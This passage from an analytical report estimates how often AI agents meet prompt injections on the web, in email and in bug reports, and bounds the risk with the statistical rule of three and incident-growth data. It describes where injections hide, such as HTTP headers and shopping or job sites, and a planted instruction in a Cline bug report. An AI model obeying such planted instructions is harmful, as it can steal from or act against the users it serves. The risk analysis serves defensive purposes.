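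Real agents follow search results and links that suit the task rather than reading pages at random, so the risk depends on what the user wants done. Khodayari and colleagues found higher rates of injection on sites for job listings, web hosting and shopping, even among some of the more popular ones, and lower rates on sites for banking and air travel. An agent that compares prices in small online shops will probably encounter more injections than one that checks a bank's opening hours.

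The number of injections that reach the model also depends on the form in which the agent receives a page. Of the 12,075 injections in the Common Crawl sample, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page itself. If a program gives the model only the page's text, the model never sees those injections. The measured compliance rates may already reflect some of this, because the researchers' plain-text versions had no headers either. However, Khodayari and colleagues call their count of injections a lower bound, so the true number may be higher.

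The estimate does not apply when an attacker chooses the target. Whoever planted the instruction in Cline's bug report could be almost certain that the agent would read it. An attacker who emails a company that uses an automatic mail assistant can be nearly as certain. For such attacks, the useful denominator is the number of attempts, and a billion uneventful sessions elsewhere are almost no evidence of whether the next attack will succeed.

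The number of attempts is unknown, and incident catalogues can't supply it. Kumar and colleagues point out that people seldom report controls that worked, and they warn against using their registry to calculate attack success rates.

### What a clean record can prove

A company that has run many agent sessions without a known injection can use the statistical "rule of three" to estimate how high the risk could still be. If no event occurs in *n* observed sessions, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an event per session is about 3/*n*.

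The rule follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If each session independently has a chance *p* of harm, the chance that *n* sessions all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After a million harmless sessions, the bound is 3 per million. The rule also works fairly well for small numbers of sessions. It gives 20% for 15 sessions and 10% for 30. Wang and colleagues, using a slightly different formula, get about 20% and 11% for rebuilt incidents in which no session ended in harm.

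The bound holds for the rebuilds because a program checks every session for harm. In ordinary use, "no known injection" means only that nobody noticed one. If people notice a share *d* of the harmful sessions, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). Suppose the company with a million sessions would notice 1 harmful injection in 100. Its bound is then 300 per million instead of 3, so hundreds of thefts could have occurred without any being noticed. If the company would notice none, its record sets no bound.

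The rule also applies only if future sessions resemble past ones. A million coding sessions are weak evidence about an assistant that reads email, as is a year without incidents about an agent that has since gained the ability to make payments.

The worldwide record contains two known events instead of none, which raises the 3 in the rule to about 6.3. The rule still requires the number of sessions and the share of harm that people notice. Neither is known, so the record can only give a minimum. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that incident databases are a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. Even a lower bound requires the recorded cases to be correct. The evidence in the Cline case is partly circumstantial, so the minimum from the two best-documented injections is one or two.

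### Whether harm has grown faster than use

In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, the monthly rate of incidents without an attacker rose about sevenfold between 2025 and the first ten months of 2026, while the rate of incidents with an attacker rose by about 40%. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026 alone. Recorded accidents therefore seem to have grown at a broadly similar pace to use, and recorded attacks much more slowly.

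The comparison is rough because Codex is a single product, and some of its new users may have switched from a competitor. But its competitors were also growing, and Anthropic says the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Since each user also gives agents more work than before, accidents per task may have fallen even if accidents per user have not.

For attacks, the comparison is a poor measure of harm, because most of the recorded incidents are researchers' demonstrations, and these need not become more common as more people use agents. The 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild would be a better measure, but nobody can compare them with use without a yearly breakdown.

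*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, 2023 to 2025, but for advanced AI in general. Its index of incidents combines reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and data from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and harmful content. Its index of use combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by over 80% in two years. The largest gap was between incidents in the database, which roughly doubled, and business spending on access to models, which grew 25-fold.

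The decline does not depend on any single set of data. Trout and colleagues recalculated it 45 times, leaving out one or two data series each time, and found it in 44 of the results. But this check can't detect a bias that affects most of the series. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI has become routine and individual failures have become less newsworthy. If the share of incidents that become public had also fallen by 80%, that would account for the entire apparent improvement.

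Their result also applies mostly to chatbots, which account for much of the data in both indices, and it does not measure the size of losses. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe even as incidents per unit of use decline. That increase in severity could matter more to an insurer or a victim than the average.

There are too few documented harmful injections to show a trend. The two best-documented cases both happened in 2026, but if such cases had been equally likely in every month from January 2025 to October 2026, there would still be about a one in five chance of both falling in 2026.
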